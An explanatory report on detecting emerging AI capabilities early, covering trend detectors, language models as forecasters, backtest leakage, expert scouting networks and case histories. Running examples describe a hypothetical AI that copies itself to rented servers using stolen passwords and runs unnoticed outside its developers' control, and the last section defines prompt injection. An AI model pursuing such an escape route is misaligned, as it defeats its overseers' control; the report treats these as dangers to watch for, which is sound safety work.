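BERTrend classed attention, the technique behind today's language models, as a weak signal before June 2017 and as a strong one after researchers introduced the transformer that month. That was a useful alarm, but attention already had a name. COVID-19 is a closer example of detecting something before it has a name. BERTrend can also compare each document with a description that an expert supplies, and Boutaleb and colleagues gave it "Diseases, Outbreaks, Illnesses, Viruses". It flagged an article of 6 January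 2020 about a mysterious pneumonia-like virus, more than a month before the disease was officially named and 12 days before the fully automatic version detected the topic. It also flagged a November 2019 article about a virus that had closed schools in Colorado, which may have had nothing to do with the pandemic. Boutaleb and colleagues do not report how many other articles matched the description, so it is unknown how many false alarms came with the 12-day lead.

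The sorting rule produces weak signals even when nothing important is happening, because about 40% of the popularity values in any window lie between the two thresholds. The news articles produced a manageable 10 to 20 weak signals every two days, and the preprints consistently produced more. Boutaleb and colleagues concede that weak signals and noise behave very similarly, and that changes in popularity are not an ideal way to tell them apart.

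The settings also favour topics whose papers appear close together. Suppose two papers on self-copying AI systems appear in the same week and form a topic with a popularity of 2. With λ at 0.01, one week without new papers reduces this to 1.2, a second to 0.17 and a third to 0.002. Later papers would have to build up the topic's popularity almost from zero. Because clustering takes place within each week and needs at least two texts, twelve papers published in twelve different weeks might never form a topic. An analyst could use longer periods and slower decay. They could also supply a description such as "AI systems that copy themselves", but only if they already suspected the capability.

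### Words that change their meaning

People sometimes use an old word for a new finding. "Jailbreak" meant removing the restrictions on a phone before it meant tricking a language model into ignoring its rules. *NoLBERT* (2025) gives the example of "running a program", which meant organising an event in the early 1900s and executing computer code by the end of the century. A search for unfamiliar phrases would miss both changes.

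An analyst can detect such drift by training separate word embeddings on the texts of each period and checking whether a word's nearest neighbours have changed. "Jailbreak", for example, would move away from "phone" and towards "prompt". This method is less useful for early warning because a word's embedding reflects all its uses. If 1,000 papers a year use "replication" in the old sense and 12 use it for AI systems that copy themselves, the average use moves only 1.2% of the way towards the new meaning. A more sensitive method would be to embed each occurrence separately and look for a small new group among them.

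Word embeddings can also suggest connections that nobody has yet made. The best-known evidence is Tshitoyan and colleagues' *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature* (2019). They trained embeddings on 3.3 million abstracts and ranked materials by how close their names were to "thermoelectric", which describes materials that turn heat into electricity. To test the ranking, they retrained the embeddings only on abstracts available up to a given year and took the 50 highest-ranked materials that nobody had yet studied as thermoelectrics. On average, those materials were eight times as likely as a randomly chosen unstudied material to be studied as thermoelectrics within the next five years.

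The backtest was fair because each set of embeddings was trained without later text. It is evidence that old papers can contain traces of later findings. But both the material and the property already had names, so Tshitoyan and colleagues were predicting a new link between known concepts, much like the link forecasts in the previous section. To find dangerous uses this way, an analyst would have to know which property to ask about.

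### Language models as readers

Language models can read papers directly and explain why a finding might matter. Zhou and colleagues ran one of the most relevant tests of how well these models spot early signals. They asked seven systems to name the lesser-known problems and methods from 2019 to 2023 that later became important to each of 25 established AI topics, such as large language models and machine unlearning. The systems were supposed to use only evidence from before 2024.

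Zhou and colleagues made the answer key by extracting 133,426 candidate ideas from abstracts. They kept those that had started small, grown steadily and become at least 20% more frequent in 2024 than at their earlier peak. Two AI researchers accepted 66 of the 125 that passed as valid signals, or about 0.05% of all the candidates.

The best system, DeepSeek-R1, had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 10.1%, which corresponds to a critical success index of about 5%. Its first ten suggestions for each topic and type of signal covered 18.5% of the signals in the answer key. In most errors, a system named a neighbouring problem or described the right one too broadly.

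These scores somewhat understate the systems' performance. Each list had to contain at least ten suggestions, but the answer key had only about two signals per list, so even a perfect forecaster would have had a precision of about 22% and an F1 of about 36%. The answer key was also incomplete. When two annotators checked 100 unmatched suggestions, they judged 57% and 49% of them plausible weak signals, although "plausible" is a low bar. No human experts attempted the task, so it isn't clear how well a specialist would have done. On the other hand, the systems were given the topics that had become important, which an analyst wouldn't know in advance.

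Searching the literature more helped only up to a point. One research agent covered 6.6% of the signals without searching, 18.2% with up to eight rounds of searching, and 10.4% with no limit on searches.

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher scores on a task that sounds similar. Models read recent papers from one of 52 areas of machine learning and proposed five research ideas. A second model then compared the ideas with papers from about the next four months. The best combination of model and method had a precision of 55%, and in 95% of trials at least one of its five ideas matched a later paper.

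Vague ideas match more papers, which is the main reason for caution. Li and colleagues had a model rate how general each forecast was without showing it the outcomes. The most specific forecasts came true 20.5% of the time and the most general 40.6%. The highest-scoring models also made the broadest forecasts. Even people found it hard to say what counted as a match. In an earlier round of the project, eight annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance.

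GPT-4.1 also did better when it read a summary of the literature instead of individual abstracts. It had at least one match in 76% of trials with a one-paragraph summary of up to 60 papers, compared with 49% with up to 20 recent abstracts. A summary is a good guide to where most of a field is going, but it is likely to leave out the one unusual paper that an analyst looking for a new danger would want to see.

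Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on scientific advances that became public after each model's training data ended. When choosing among four possible approaches to a problem, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the one that later worked 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether a particular advance would happen by a certain date, all six models were right only about half the time, and always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. The test was demanding because many of the questions were subtly altered versions of real findings.

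All six models also predicted, on average, that advances would come later than they did, by between 5 and 36 months. For a finding about opioid drugs that appeared in December 2025, GPT-5.4 predicted November 2029. The test's design explains part of this error. It includes only advances that had happened by March 2026, so a forecaster had much more room to guess too late than too early. If the models are biased beyond this effect, warnings based on their forecasts would tend to come too late. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.4 and may do better. For now, the results suggest using a language model to judge how a reported capability might work, and relying on it less to predict whether or when a capability will appear.

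### When the model has already read the answer

Tests on past events become less reliable as models are trained on more text about how those events turned out. For example, the training data of a model from 2025 covers the success of the transformer. If an analyst gives that model papers from 2016 and asks which ideas look promising, it may choose attention because of that later text. Researchers call this leakage. It can happen even if the test question isn't in the training data, because any later text that mentions the outcome is enough.

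A small amount of leakage can greatly improve a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, model it as a forecast that moves part of the way from an honest estimate towards the true outcome:

forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

Here *w* is the share of the answer that the model has absorbed, and the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the forecast would be 40% without the leaked information, and the event happened. The squared error of that forecast is 0.6², or 0.36. If *w* is 0.5, the forecast rises to 70% and the squared error falls by 75%, to 0.3², or 0.09. In general, the leak reduces the squared error by a fraction of *w* × (2 − *w*), so a *w* of 0.3 reduces it by 51%.

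The usual check for leakage is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on later ones. Zhang and Stadie show that this check is unreliable. They applied the same kind of comparison to five leading models, using only questions whose answers became known after the training data ended, and four still appeared to have leakage. This is probably because models know more about the period just before their cutoff, which legitimately helps them answer questions about the months that follow. Separating this effect from leakage requires evidence from outside the test, such as results from a similar model that could not have seen the answers.

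Telling a model to ignore what it knows from after a cutoff date doesn't work well either. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that models can't reliably tell which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff. In *TEMPO* (2026), a model told to respect a cutoff cited later share prices in its forecasts. Supplying documents selected with a strict date filter did not solve the problem and often made it worse. Special training reduced leakage from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%.

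The cleanest solution is to train a model only on text from before the cutoff. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a model from scratch for each year, and *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) offers a series of models, including one whose knowledge stops in 1999. These models are much weaker than the leading ones, so their results are better treated as a lower bound on what a leading model could achieve without having seen later text.

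Leakage affects the studies of weak signals to different degrees. Wu and colleagues avoid it in their main results by using later events. Zhou and colleagues could filter the documents some systems retrieved, but could only instruct the others, including DeepSeek-R1, to ignore information from after 2023. The best score of 10.1% may therefore be too high. Embeddings can also leak. The network BERTrend uses came out in 2021, after the rise of the transformer and the start of the pandemic, so it may have learned from later text which early documents belonged together.

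### Odd papers, familiar neighbours and invented summaries

A paper can be far from all earlier work because it is badly written, very short or unusually vague. Li and colleagues note that vague forecasts can score as distant from earlier papers, while useful extensions of existing work stay close to them. The rewording experiment suggests that style alone moves a text only a little. Length and topic have a larger effect, and *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* corrects for both by dividing each similarity score by the typical score for human writing of the same length and field. This makes scores comparable across lengths and fields, but a vague paper will still look more original than it is.

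The opposite error is more serious for early warning because it hides new work among old. An embedding network places texts according to the subjects in its training data, so it may put a new ability next to the most similar familiar one. It also represents each text as a whole, so the abstract of the earlier paper on "persistence across sessions" would be placed among papers on software agents, and its embedding might not reflect the self-copying finding at all. Embedding every paragraph, as BERTrend does with long documents, makes the finding more likely to be detected, but it also produces many more texts to sort and many more false alarms.

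Language models also tend towards the familiar. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write the title and abstract of a real future paper from its main references. On a 10-point scale of similarity to the real paper, the best system scored 5.9, while submitting one of the references scored 4.3. When models generated a whole year of AI papers, the results were less varied and less novel than the papers people wrote that year. A model that reads for weak signals may also treat a new finding as another example of something familiar. In Wu and colleagues' tests, giving models extra literature improved their forecasts but did not remove the weakness.

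Results also depend on settings. When Boutaleb and colleagues lowered BERTrend's merging threshold to between 0.5 and 0.6, a few huge topics absorbed most of the others and the boundaries between noise and signal became unstable. Above 0.8, the system produced a very large number of tiny topics. Varying the window length from 2 to 30 days made little difference. The best way to guard against misleading results is to repeat the analysis with other settings and check which findings hold. Zhou and colleagues did this for the seven AI topics in which they had found no valid signals. They merged their groups again at seven looser thresholds, and none of the 5,411 combinations contained a signal they had missed.

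The last error arises when a language model explains an alarm to the analyst. BERTrend can prompt GPT-4o to summarise what has changed in a topic and what might follow, and instructs it to use only the documents provided, but Boutaleb and colleagues did not measure how often the summaries were accurate. Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases*, warn that experts have to check such output for fabrications. They found a milder failure in their own trial, where Microsoft's Copilot gave practically the same answer when they asked about different types of weak signals of disease outbreaks and then about signals that an outbreak would spread.

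The closest thing to a tested safeguard is the method for limiting leakage in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*. It breaks a model's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of the evidence for each one and makes the model rewrite any that fail. In 2,769 forecasts, this kept leakage low without losing much accuracy. The same procedure could check whether each claim in a summary appears in the papers, though a summary could pass and still leave out the most important finding.

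## Asking people: expert scouting networks

All the detectors described so far start from published text. People often learn of a new ability earlier, because they attend demonstrations, read unpublished drafts and talk to colleagues. An expert scouting network is a standing group of people who report and judge early signs of change in their own fields.

Asking people is useful because a specialist can recognize a danger from very little evidence. A security researcher who watches an AI system copy itself onto a rented server can see the danger without waiting for a term to spread or a cluster to form. The researcher can report it without choosing between "self-exfiltration" and "autonomous replication", because "it copied itself to a machine we don't control" is clear enough. A colleague who has heard of a similar result elsewhere can then make the connection, and either of them can ask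 what the other means. The pairs in Brennan's card-matching study came to share terms quickly through this kind of exchange.

*Technology Scouting*, a study of Deutsche Telekom and British Telecom, argues that scouts can detect advances in technology sooner than patent or publication searches can. This is plausible because term counts and citation bursts respond slowly to new work.

### Weak signals

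A weak signal is an early, ambiguous sign of a change that may or may not prove important. The idea comes from the management theorist Igor Ansoff, who wrote soon after the Arab oil embargo had caught many large companies unprepared. In *Managing Strategic Surprise by Response to Weak Signals*, Ansoff (1975) pointed out that most of these companies had modern forecasting and planning systems, even though similar surprises since the early 1950s had usually been blamed on a lack of them. He wanted managers to start responding while their information was still vague, taking cheap steps at first and more expensive ones as the information became clearer.

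When someone reports a dangerous AI capability, an easy first step might be to ask a second laboratory to repeat the demonstration, but even that requires somebody to take the report seriously. A scouting network can therefore fail even when one of its scouts has noticed the right thing. Miles and colleagues note that most data are noisy, so people rarely treat one odd observation as grounds for an alarm. They look for more evidence, which may be just as ambiguous. *Building Hyper-Awareness* (Shankar, Bettenmann and Giones, 2023) argues that many organisations scan for weak signals but most dismiss what they find as anomalies.

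### How a scan works

The best-documented network of this kind looks for threats and opportunities in nature conservation. William Sutherland, a conservation biologist at the University of Cambridge, has led a yearly horizon scan since 2009. A horizon scan is a systematic search for early signs of change. The one described in *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026* went roughly as follows:

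1. **Recruiting.** The organisers assembled 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers.
2. **Collecting reports.** Each member submitted two to five issues that were new or little known and might affect conservation in the next five to ten years. Members drew on their own research and also canvassed their contacts, so the scan reached many more than 26 people. The result was a list of 96 issues.
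3. **Scoring.** The members scored the whole list.
4. **Discussion.** They discussed the 35 highest-ranked issues at a workshop.
5. **Rescoring.** They scored those issues again and published the top 15.

The scoring follows the Delphi technique, in which people give their judgements separately and anonymously, learn what the group thinks, and then judge again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. *A horizon scan of global biological conservation issues for 2024* ranked topics in both rounds by novelty and by how likely they were to affect conservation. Judging novelty keeps out well-known problems, however serious they are.

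The procedure takes little time. If a member spends two minutes on each issue, scoring 96 issues takes a little over three hours. Miles and colleagues describe a step before all of these, deciding what the scan is for, which affects the results more than it might seem to. The 2024 list included benchtop DNA printers because of what they might mean for wildlife and ecosystems, whereas a panel on biological weapons would have asked different questions about the same machine.

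Averaging the scores can screen out the reports that matter most for early warning. Suppose 25 members have never heard of a finding and give it 30 points out of 100, while the one member who saw the demonstration gives it 100. The average is about 33, so a familiar topic that everyone rates at 50 ranks well above it. If the finding isn't selected for the workshop, the one person who understands it never gets to explain it. A panel on dangerous capabilities could let each member send one issue straight to discussion, though this would make the meeting longer.

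### Scouts at Deutsche Telekom

A company can run a scouting network continuously instead of once a year. *Harnessing a network of experts for competitive advantage* (Rohrbeck, 2010) uses case studies and 43 interviews to examine scouting at three large, long-established European telephone companies. An earlier paper, *Strategic Foresight in multinational enterprises* (Rohrbeck, Arnold and Heuer, 2007), describes the process at one of them, Deutsche Telekom.

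Three units at the company scanned without a fixed question. One looked at products already on sale in leading markets, another at customers' needs and the third at emerging technologies. For technology, the company relied mainly on an international network of scouts. One scout, a Berlin firm, covered Japan and South Korea from October 2006. According to UX Berlin's *Technology Radar (Reloaded)*, the firm found more than a hundred new developments and wrote profiles of over sixty technologies, from domestic robots to multiplayer games on mobile phones.

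The units sent their reports throughout the company, but the reports gave readers no way to say what they wanted to know, so business units could also ask for a workshop on the findings. The technology unit also held regular one-day workshops for strategists, technical experts and product managers. At one of these, participants combined two reports. The first described how groups of people on the internet solve their own problems and sometimes start a much larger trend, and the second described the difficulty of using telephone, e-mail and text messages together. This led to a project on tools for communities, and then to two prototypes, one that let party-goers share photos and plans by phone and another that helped mothers fit their children's sports around household chores.

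Neither report would have led to this project by itself, which is a good argument for bringing scouts from different fields together. However, the case is weak evidence that such networks are accurate, because it is a single success, described by three people who worked at the company's own laboratories, and it was judged a success because a project began. A network that looks for dangers would need a different final step, such as an independent test of the reported ability and a named person who must decide how to respond to the result.

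Deutsche Telekom later added online tools. Future Screening (2013) describes one that let the company's 230,000 employees submit observations, judge them together and pass them on to innovation managers. Opening a network to everyone makes it less likely that a sign goes unreported, but greatly increases the number of reports to read.

### What became of the first conservation scan

After the tenth annual scan, the conservation group assessed how each of the 15 topics it had chosen in 2009 had developed in the scientific literature and the news. According to *Ten Years On*, five topics, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had a low effect and three had not emerged.

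The precision is 33% if only widespread effects count as correct, and 73% if moderate effects count too. With just 15 topics, the 95% confidence interval for the stricter figure is wide, running from about 15% to 58%. The scanning group also judged its own list, and "moderate" is vague enough to allow generous ratings.

A warning that leads people to prevent a harm can look like a false positive to a reviewer who checks only whether the harm occurred. Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) gives the example of unregulated fishing in the central Arctic, which international agreements partly averted. Mongabay concludes that the purpose of horizon scanning is preparedness, not accuracy. This is a reasonable point, but it would also excuse any false alarm. A reviewer can distinguish successful warnings from false alarms by checking whether anybody acted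 on the warning and whether the danger was real at the time.

The review started from the published list, so it does not measure recall. The group could estimate part of the miss rate with little extra work by also following the issues it rejected, of which there were 81 in the 2026 scan. If ten of them had widespread effects by 2036, the panel would know that its scoring had rejected good reports. The count would still omit issues that nobody submitted.

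### How accurate technology forecasts have been

Researchers have checked many more technology forecasts than horizon scans. A forecaster names a technology and a date, while a scout reports something that already exists in an early form, but studies of forecasts still give some idea of how far to trust expert judgement. Their results depend heavily on how they define success.

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) examined nine features that might explain why some forecasts succeed. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods were the most accurate overall, but expert forecasts had the highest number of events that eventually happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will occur, while quantitative methods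 are best at predicting when. For early warning, knowing whether a capability will appear is probably more useful than knowing when.

Under their strict rule for success, an event had to happen within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date (Kott and Perconti, 2018, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*). A forecast made in 2000 for 2010 was correct if the event came between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of those for longer periods.

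Kott and Perconti's own figure was far higher, an average score of 76%. They took 81 forecasts of military technology in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists judged the forecasts, with at least four judging each one. A forecast counted as entirely true if, anywhere in the world, the technology had passed its tests as a complete system, was on sale or was in use, even experimentally. Partly correct forecasts earned partial credit.

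Several choices made this test easier than the one Fye and colleagues used. A forecast for 2020 counted as correct even if the technology arrived in 2003. Kott and Perconti left out statements too vague to judge and technologies too sensitive to assess from open sources. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, which could have made the test easier or harder. Their list includes nearly opposite forecasts, such as one that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and another that no laser weapons would be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was almost certain to score well. They did not compare the forecasts with a simple rule, such as predicting that every weapon already under development would be ready in 25 years.

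| Study | Forecasts | Rule for success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ten Years On* | 15 conservation issues chosen in 2009 | Widespread effects ten years later | 33% |
| Fye and colleagues, as reported by Kott and Perconti | Dated technology events, up to 10 years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 38–39% |
| The same | Dated technology events, 11 or more years ahead | Within 30% of the forecast period | 14% |
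| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | Technology available by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

Accuracy also varied by subject. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, communication, computing and command scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and armour. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reviewed 100 innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had forecast in 1967 for the rest of the century. A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80% of those on computers and communication. The paper's explanation is that the steady fall in the cost of computing was already visible in 1967. This is mildly encouraging for AI, where the amount of computing used in training has also followed a steady trend, but such trends do not show which particular abilities will appear.

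None of these success rates includes misses, the developments that forecasters failed to predict. Kott and Perconti call this perhaps the most profound limitation of their work, because a country that fails to anticipate an important weapon may face a catastrophic surprise. They also mention a study of mental health care that comes closer to testing for both false alarms and misses. In 1981, forecasters considered 18 scenarios and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved correct. But the study covered only those 18 scenarios, so it could not count developments that nobody had imagined.

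### Artificial canaries

A panel can also decide in advance what its scouts should look for. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a way to find early warning signs, or "canaries", of major AI developments. Experts start from an event that concerns them and list the milestones that lead to it. They then draw a causal graph, with arrows showing which milestones depend on which others. The milestones that many others depend on become the canaries.

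Suppose the event is an AI system that copies itself and keeps running outside its developers' control. The experts might list five milestones: completing long tasks without help, renting computers online, finding and using passwords, copying its own files to another machine, and running there unnoticed. Renting computers and using passwords both depend on completing long tasks. Copying depends on both of those, and running unnoticed depends on copying. By this count, the canary is the ability to complete long tasks, because all four other milestones depend on it. Only two depend on renting computers, the same two depend on using passwords, and one depends on copying.

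That canary's warning would be early but not specific, because much ordinary office work relies on the same ability. Watching for the use of stolen passwords would give less warning time but fewer false alarms. The graph helps experts make this choice openly. It also helps with the naming problem, since a scout who knows that the use of stolen passwords matters can report it whatever name appears in a paper.

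Cremer and Whittlestone support the method by arguing that abilities tend to build on one another. They point out that a few advances, such as the standard procedure for training neural networks, led to unexpectedly fast progress in image recognition, translation and speech recognition. They illustrate the method with harmful effects of language models on democracy and with progress towards high-level machine intelligence, but they describe it as a prototype, and the examples do not test whether the canaries give a reliable warning. The milestones may not arrive in order. If a larger model gains several abilities in the same training run, the canary and the danger may appear at the same time. The experts also have to imagine the event before they can draw its graph, so the method is of little use against a danger that nobody has thought of.

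### How well people have forecast AI progress

Surveys that ask AI researchers when a milestone will arrive have well-known problems. Cremer and Whittlestone point to ambiguous questions, narrow definitions of expertise and respondents with no training in forecasting. Experts also disagree widely about dates, and a survey can't show which of them is right.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on various risks made predictions and tried to persuade one another. Some questions were about how well AI systems would do on standard tests by 2025. In 2025, the institute reported the probabilities the two groups had given to the results that AI systems actually achieved.

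| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected progress would be slower than it was on all four questions. The typical superforecaster expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030, but it came in July 2025, only three years after they made their forecasts. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts of technology in general were as likely to be too early as too late, so consistently forecasting too late may be a particular problem with AI. But there were only four questions, and a single surprise about the pace of language models could explain all four errors.

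Another of the institute's studies asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a team of leading virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. Most expected this after 2030, but tests by the institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio indicated that a model had already reached that level in April 2025. The experts lacked up-to-date knowledge of what the models could do, though they understood the danger well. Their median estimate was that such an ability would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 0.3% to 1.5%.

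This weakens the claim that specialists will recognise a danger early. A virologist can judge a demonstration only after seeing one, and people who test new models may not know enough virology to understand what they have seen. A scouting network needs both specialists and testers, and they need to talk to each other often.

### Blind spots and bad incentives

Adding people to a panel helps only if they notice different things. Suppose each of five scouts has a 50% chance of noticing a new ability. If their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 97% of the time. If all five go to the same conferences and read the same newsletters, so that they always notice the same things, the chance is still 50%. Agreement within such a group is also weak evidence that an alarm is correct.

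The obvious remedy is to recruit more widely. The conservation scan mixes scientists with practitioners and policymakers, and Deutsche Telekom paid outsiders to watch distant markets. The 2022 tournament provides some evidence that the choice of people matters. On the AI questions, the experts gave an average probability of about 25% to what happened, compared with 10% for the superforecasters. But both groups erred in the same direction, so combining them would not have removed the error. They also remained far apart on the long-term risk from AI after months of debate, even with rewards for persuasive arguments.

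In 2025, the institute began a survey with a broader membership, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its 339 members come from computer science, AI companies, economics and policy research, and they answer new questions roughly every month. Regular rounds should reveal errors sooner than a single survey. Work on health technologies by Lerner, Robertson and Goldstein (2015), cited by Kott and Perconti, gives some support for this. It found that frequent revisions improve accuracy.

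Fashion is harder to correct for, because a fashionable risk may also be a real one. The 2026 conservation list includes low-power optical AI chips and very small machine-learning models. Both may well matter for wildlife monitoring, but AI was also a popular topic when the panel met. Scoring novelty separately from impact gives some protection, but less when the whole panel has been reading about the same subject and a minor variation looks new.

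A scout whose employer counts alarms will send too many, while one who fears ridicule will keep quiet about anything strange. One solution is to ask for probabilities and penalise the squared error, counting the outcome as 1 if the ability is real and 0 if it isn't. Scouts then minimise their expected penalty by reporting what they believe. Suppose a scout thinks a reported ability has a 20% chance of being real. If the scout says 20%, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. If the scout exaggerates and says 80%, it rises to 0.2 × 0.2² + 0.8 × 0.8², or 0.52. The rule also lets a scout report an unlikely danger without much risk, because the penalty for a 5% warning that comes to nothing is only 0.0025. But somebody has to establish later whether the ability was real, and for some reports that could take years.

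Employees of AI companies are the most valuable scouts, but they also have the strongest conflicts of interest. They may see a new ability months before anyone else, but a confidentiality agreement, a coming product launch or their own shares in the company can give them reasons to play it down. They may also have reasons to exaggerate it, since a frighteningly capable model attracts attention and investment. Anonymous scoring protects them from their colleagues' opinions but doesn't remove these motives. It would help to record each scout's employer, compare insiders' scores with outsiders', and have an independent group repeat any test that an alarm depends on.

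All these problems are easier to detect if somebody checks old lists, but people rarely do. In 2008, conservation scientists compiled a list of 100 priority questions for their field. Jucker, Wintle and colleagues, in *Ten‐year assessment of the 100 priority questions for global biodiversity conservation*, note that almost a decade passed without a published study of progress on them. The review of the first conservation scan is a welcome exception to the lack of follow-up that Gracia's survey found.

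The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) argues that a forecast can succeed without being accurate, partly because nobody can know in advance whether it is accurate. That is a fair point about a single forecast, but a network that issues a list every year can still find out how often it is right, provided it writes down at the start what would count as a correct alarm and keeps the reports it rejected.

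## Do preprints, code and forums show a capability before it has a name?

Every method described so far needs evidence. Neither a program nor an outside expert can give early warning of a capability if the people who discover it leave no public trace of it until it has a name. Supporters of automatic detection expect to find these early traces in preprints (papers posted online before peer review), shared code and models, and forum discussions.

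### What each source covers

Preprints are the easiest to search. arXiv, the main preprint server for AI research, had received 2,980,812 submissions by 12 March 2026, according to its page *Monthly Submissions* (2026). arXiv lets anyone copy and reuse its titles and abstracts, so an analyst can lawfully run any of the text-based detectors on all of them. But preprints appear late, because researchers post them only after finishing a project and writing it up.

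arXiv has also become harder for newcomers to use. Since 21 January 2026, first-time authors have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas an e-mail address from a university or research institute used to be enough. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that the rule is meant to reduce fraudulent submissions. It will probably also keep out some hobbyists with genuine findings. Physics Today (2026) describes another new rule, in force since 11 February, that requires every paper to be in English or to come with a full English translation. A single language helps an analyst who compares wording, but having to translate may delay some papers.

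Rotolo and colleagues recommended review articles as evidence of novelty, but these articles are now less likely to appear early. The Decoder reports that arXiv relies on outside peer review to filter computer science review and position papers, which AI "paper factories" can easily produce.

The server's administrators have good reason to worry about noise. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* mentions a study that found nearly 150,000 "hallucinated" references in preprints. According to CERN Courier (2026), authors who submit unchecked language-model output now risk a year's suspension. An invented reference usually does little harm to a citation detector because it matches no paper in the database, but the text around it still enters term counts and embeddings.

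Code can appear sooner than a paper, because a programmer can share an experiment the day it first runs. In 2025, GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, had about 630 million repositories (project folders), and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, had more than two million models. But much of this material is homework, copies and abandoned experiments, often with hardly any description. GitHub lets researchers study public repositories if they publish their results openly, but many repositories are private. Some abilities leave no code, because a user can bring them out by typing ordinary sentences into a chatbot.

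Forums include people who would never write a paper or publish a program, and a post can appear within minutes of a discovery. They also contain jokes, exaggerations and mistakes, and are the hardest of the three sources to collect lawfully. Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023, and in 2025 it sued the AI company Anthropic, accusing it of taking users' posts without permission. Even researchers who obtain posts may be unable to share them. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,400 TikTok captions, but data-sharing restrictions prevented the release of the text, so other teams cannot repeat the analysis on the same data.

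### Step-by-step prompting

The language model GPT-3, which OpenAI released in mid-2020, got most multiplication problems wrong when users asked directly for the answer. Early users, including players of the text game AI Dungeon, found that the model could solve such problems if they set up a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through them step by step. The writer Gwern dates this discovery to July 2020 in *NN Inner Monologue*.

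Gwern uses a simple calculation to explain why working aloud helps. If a problem has five steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. If working aloud raises the success rate for each step to 99%, the model solves the whole problem 95% of the time. A small gain on each step can therefore make a model look much more capable.

The early forum post *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly* describes using AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers by breaking the task into parts. The post calls this "factoring" and "amplification", so an analyst would have had to recognise the capability from those terms or the example. Even a search for the model's name could have missed players' posts, because AI Dungeon called its GPT-3 version "Dragon".

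Related papers followed in 2021. Gwern's bibliography, *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory*, includes one on "scratchpads", in which a model writes down intermediate results, and one on training models to check solutions to maths problems. The name that lasted, "chain-of-thought prompting", came from a paper in January 2022. Later that year, the technique raised a large Google model's score on a test of school maths problems from about 18% to 58%.

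The players had described the technique in public about 18 months before it got its name, which is what matters for early detection, whatever the disagreement about whether the academics owed them anything. Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, finds the delay worrying because a model already on public release had turned out to be much more capable than people thought. This suggests that tests before release can't reliably establish what a model can do.

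### Face-swapped video

Face-swapped video appeared first in research. In 2011 a computer graphics team published a method for replacing one person's face with another's in a video. In 2016 another team transferred a person's expressions to someone else's face in live video, and a preprint late that year described using a neural network to swap faces in photographs. Researchers called this work "face replacement", "facial reenactment" and "face swapping".

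In autumn 2017 a Reddit user called "deepfakes" swapped the faces of famous actresses into pornographic videos and posted them. Journalists reported on the videos in December, and the username soon became the name of the technology. Reddit banned the forum devoted to them in February 2018.

The technology behind deepfakes had names before the word "deepfake" existed. In 2017, it became possible for an anonymous individual to produce a passable result with an ordinary computer and free software. The danger grew as the technology took less money and skill to use, so a search for new ideas would have found little.

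### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a language model is processing, so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. It exploits a weakness of the model, but it also gives the attacker a new ability, taking control of other people's software.

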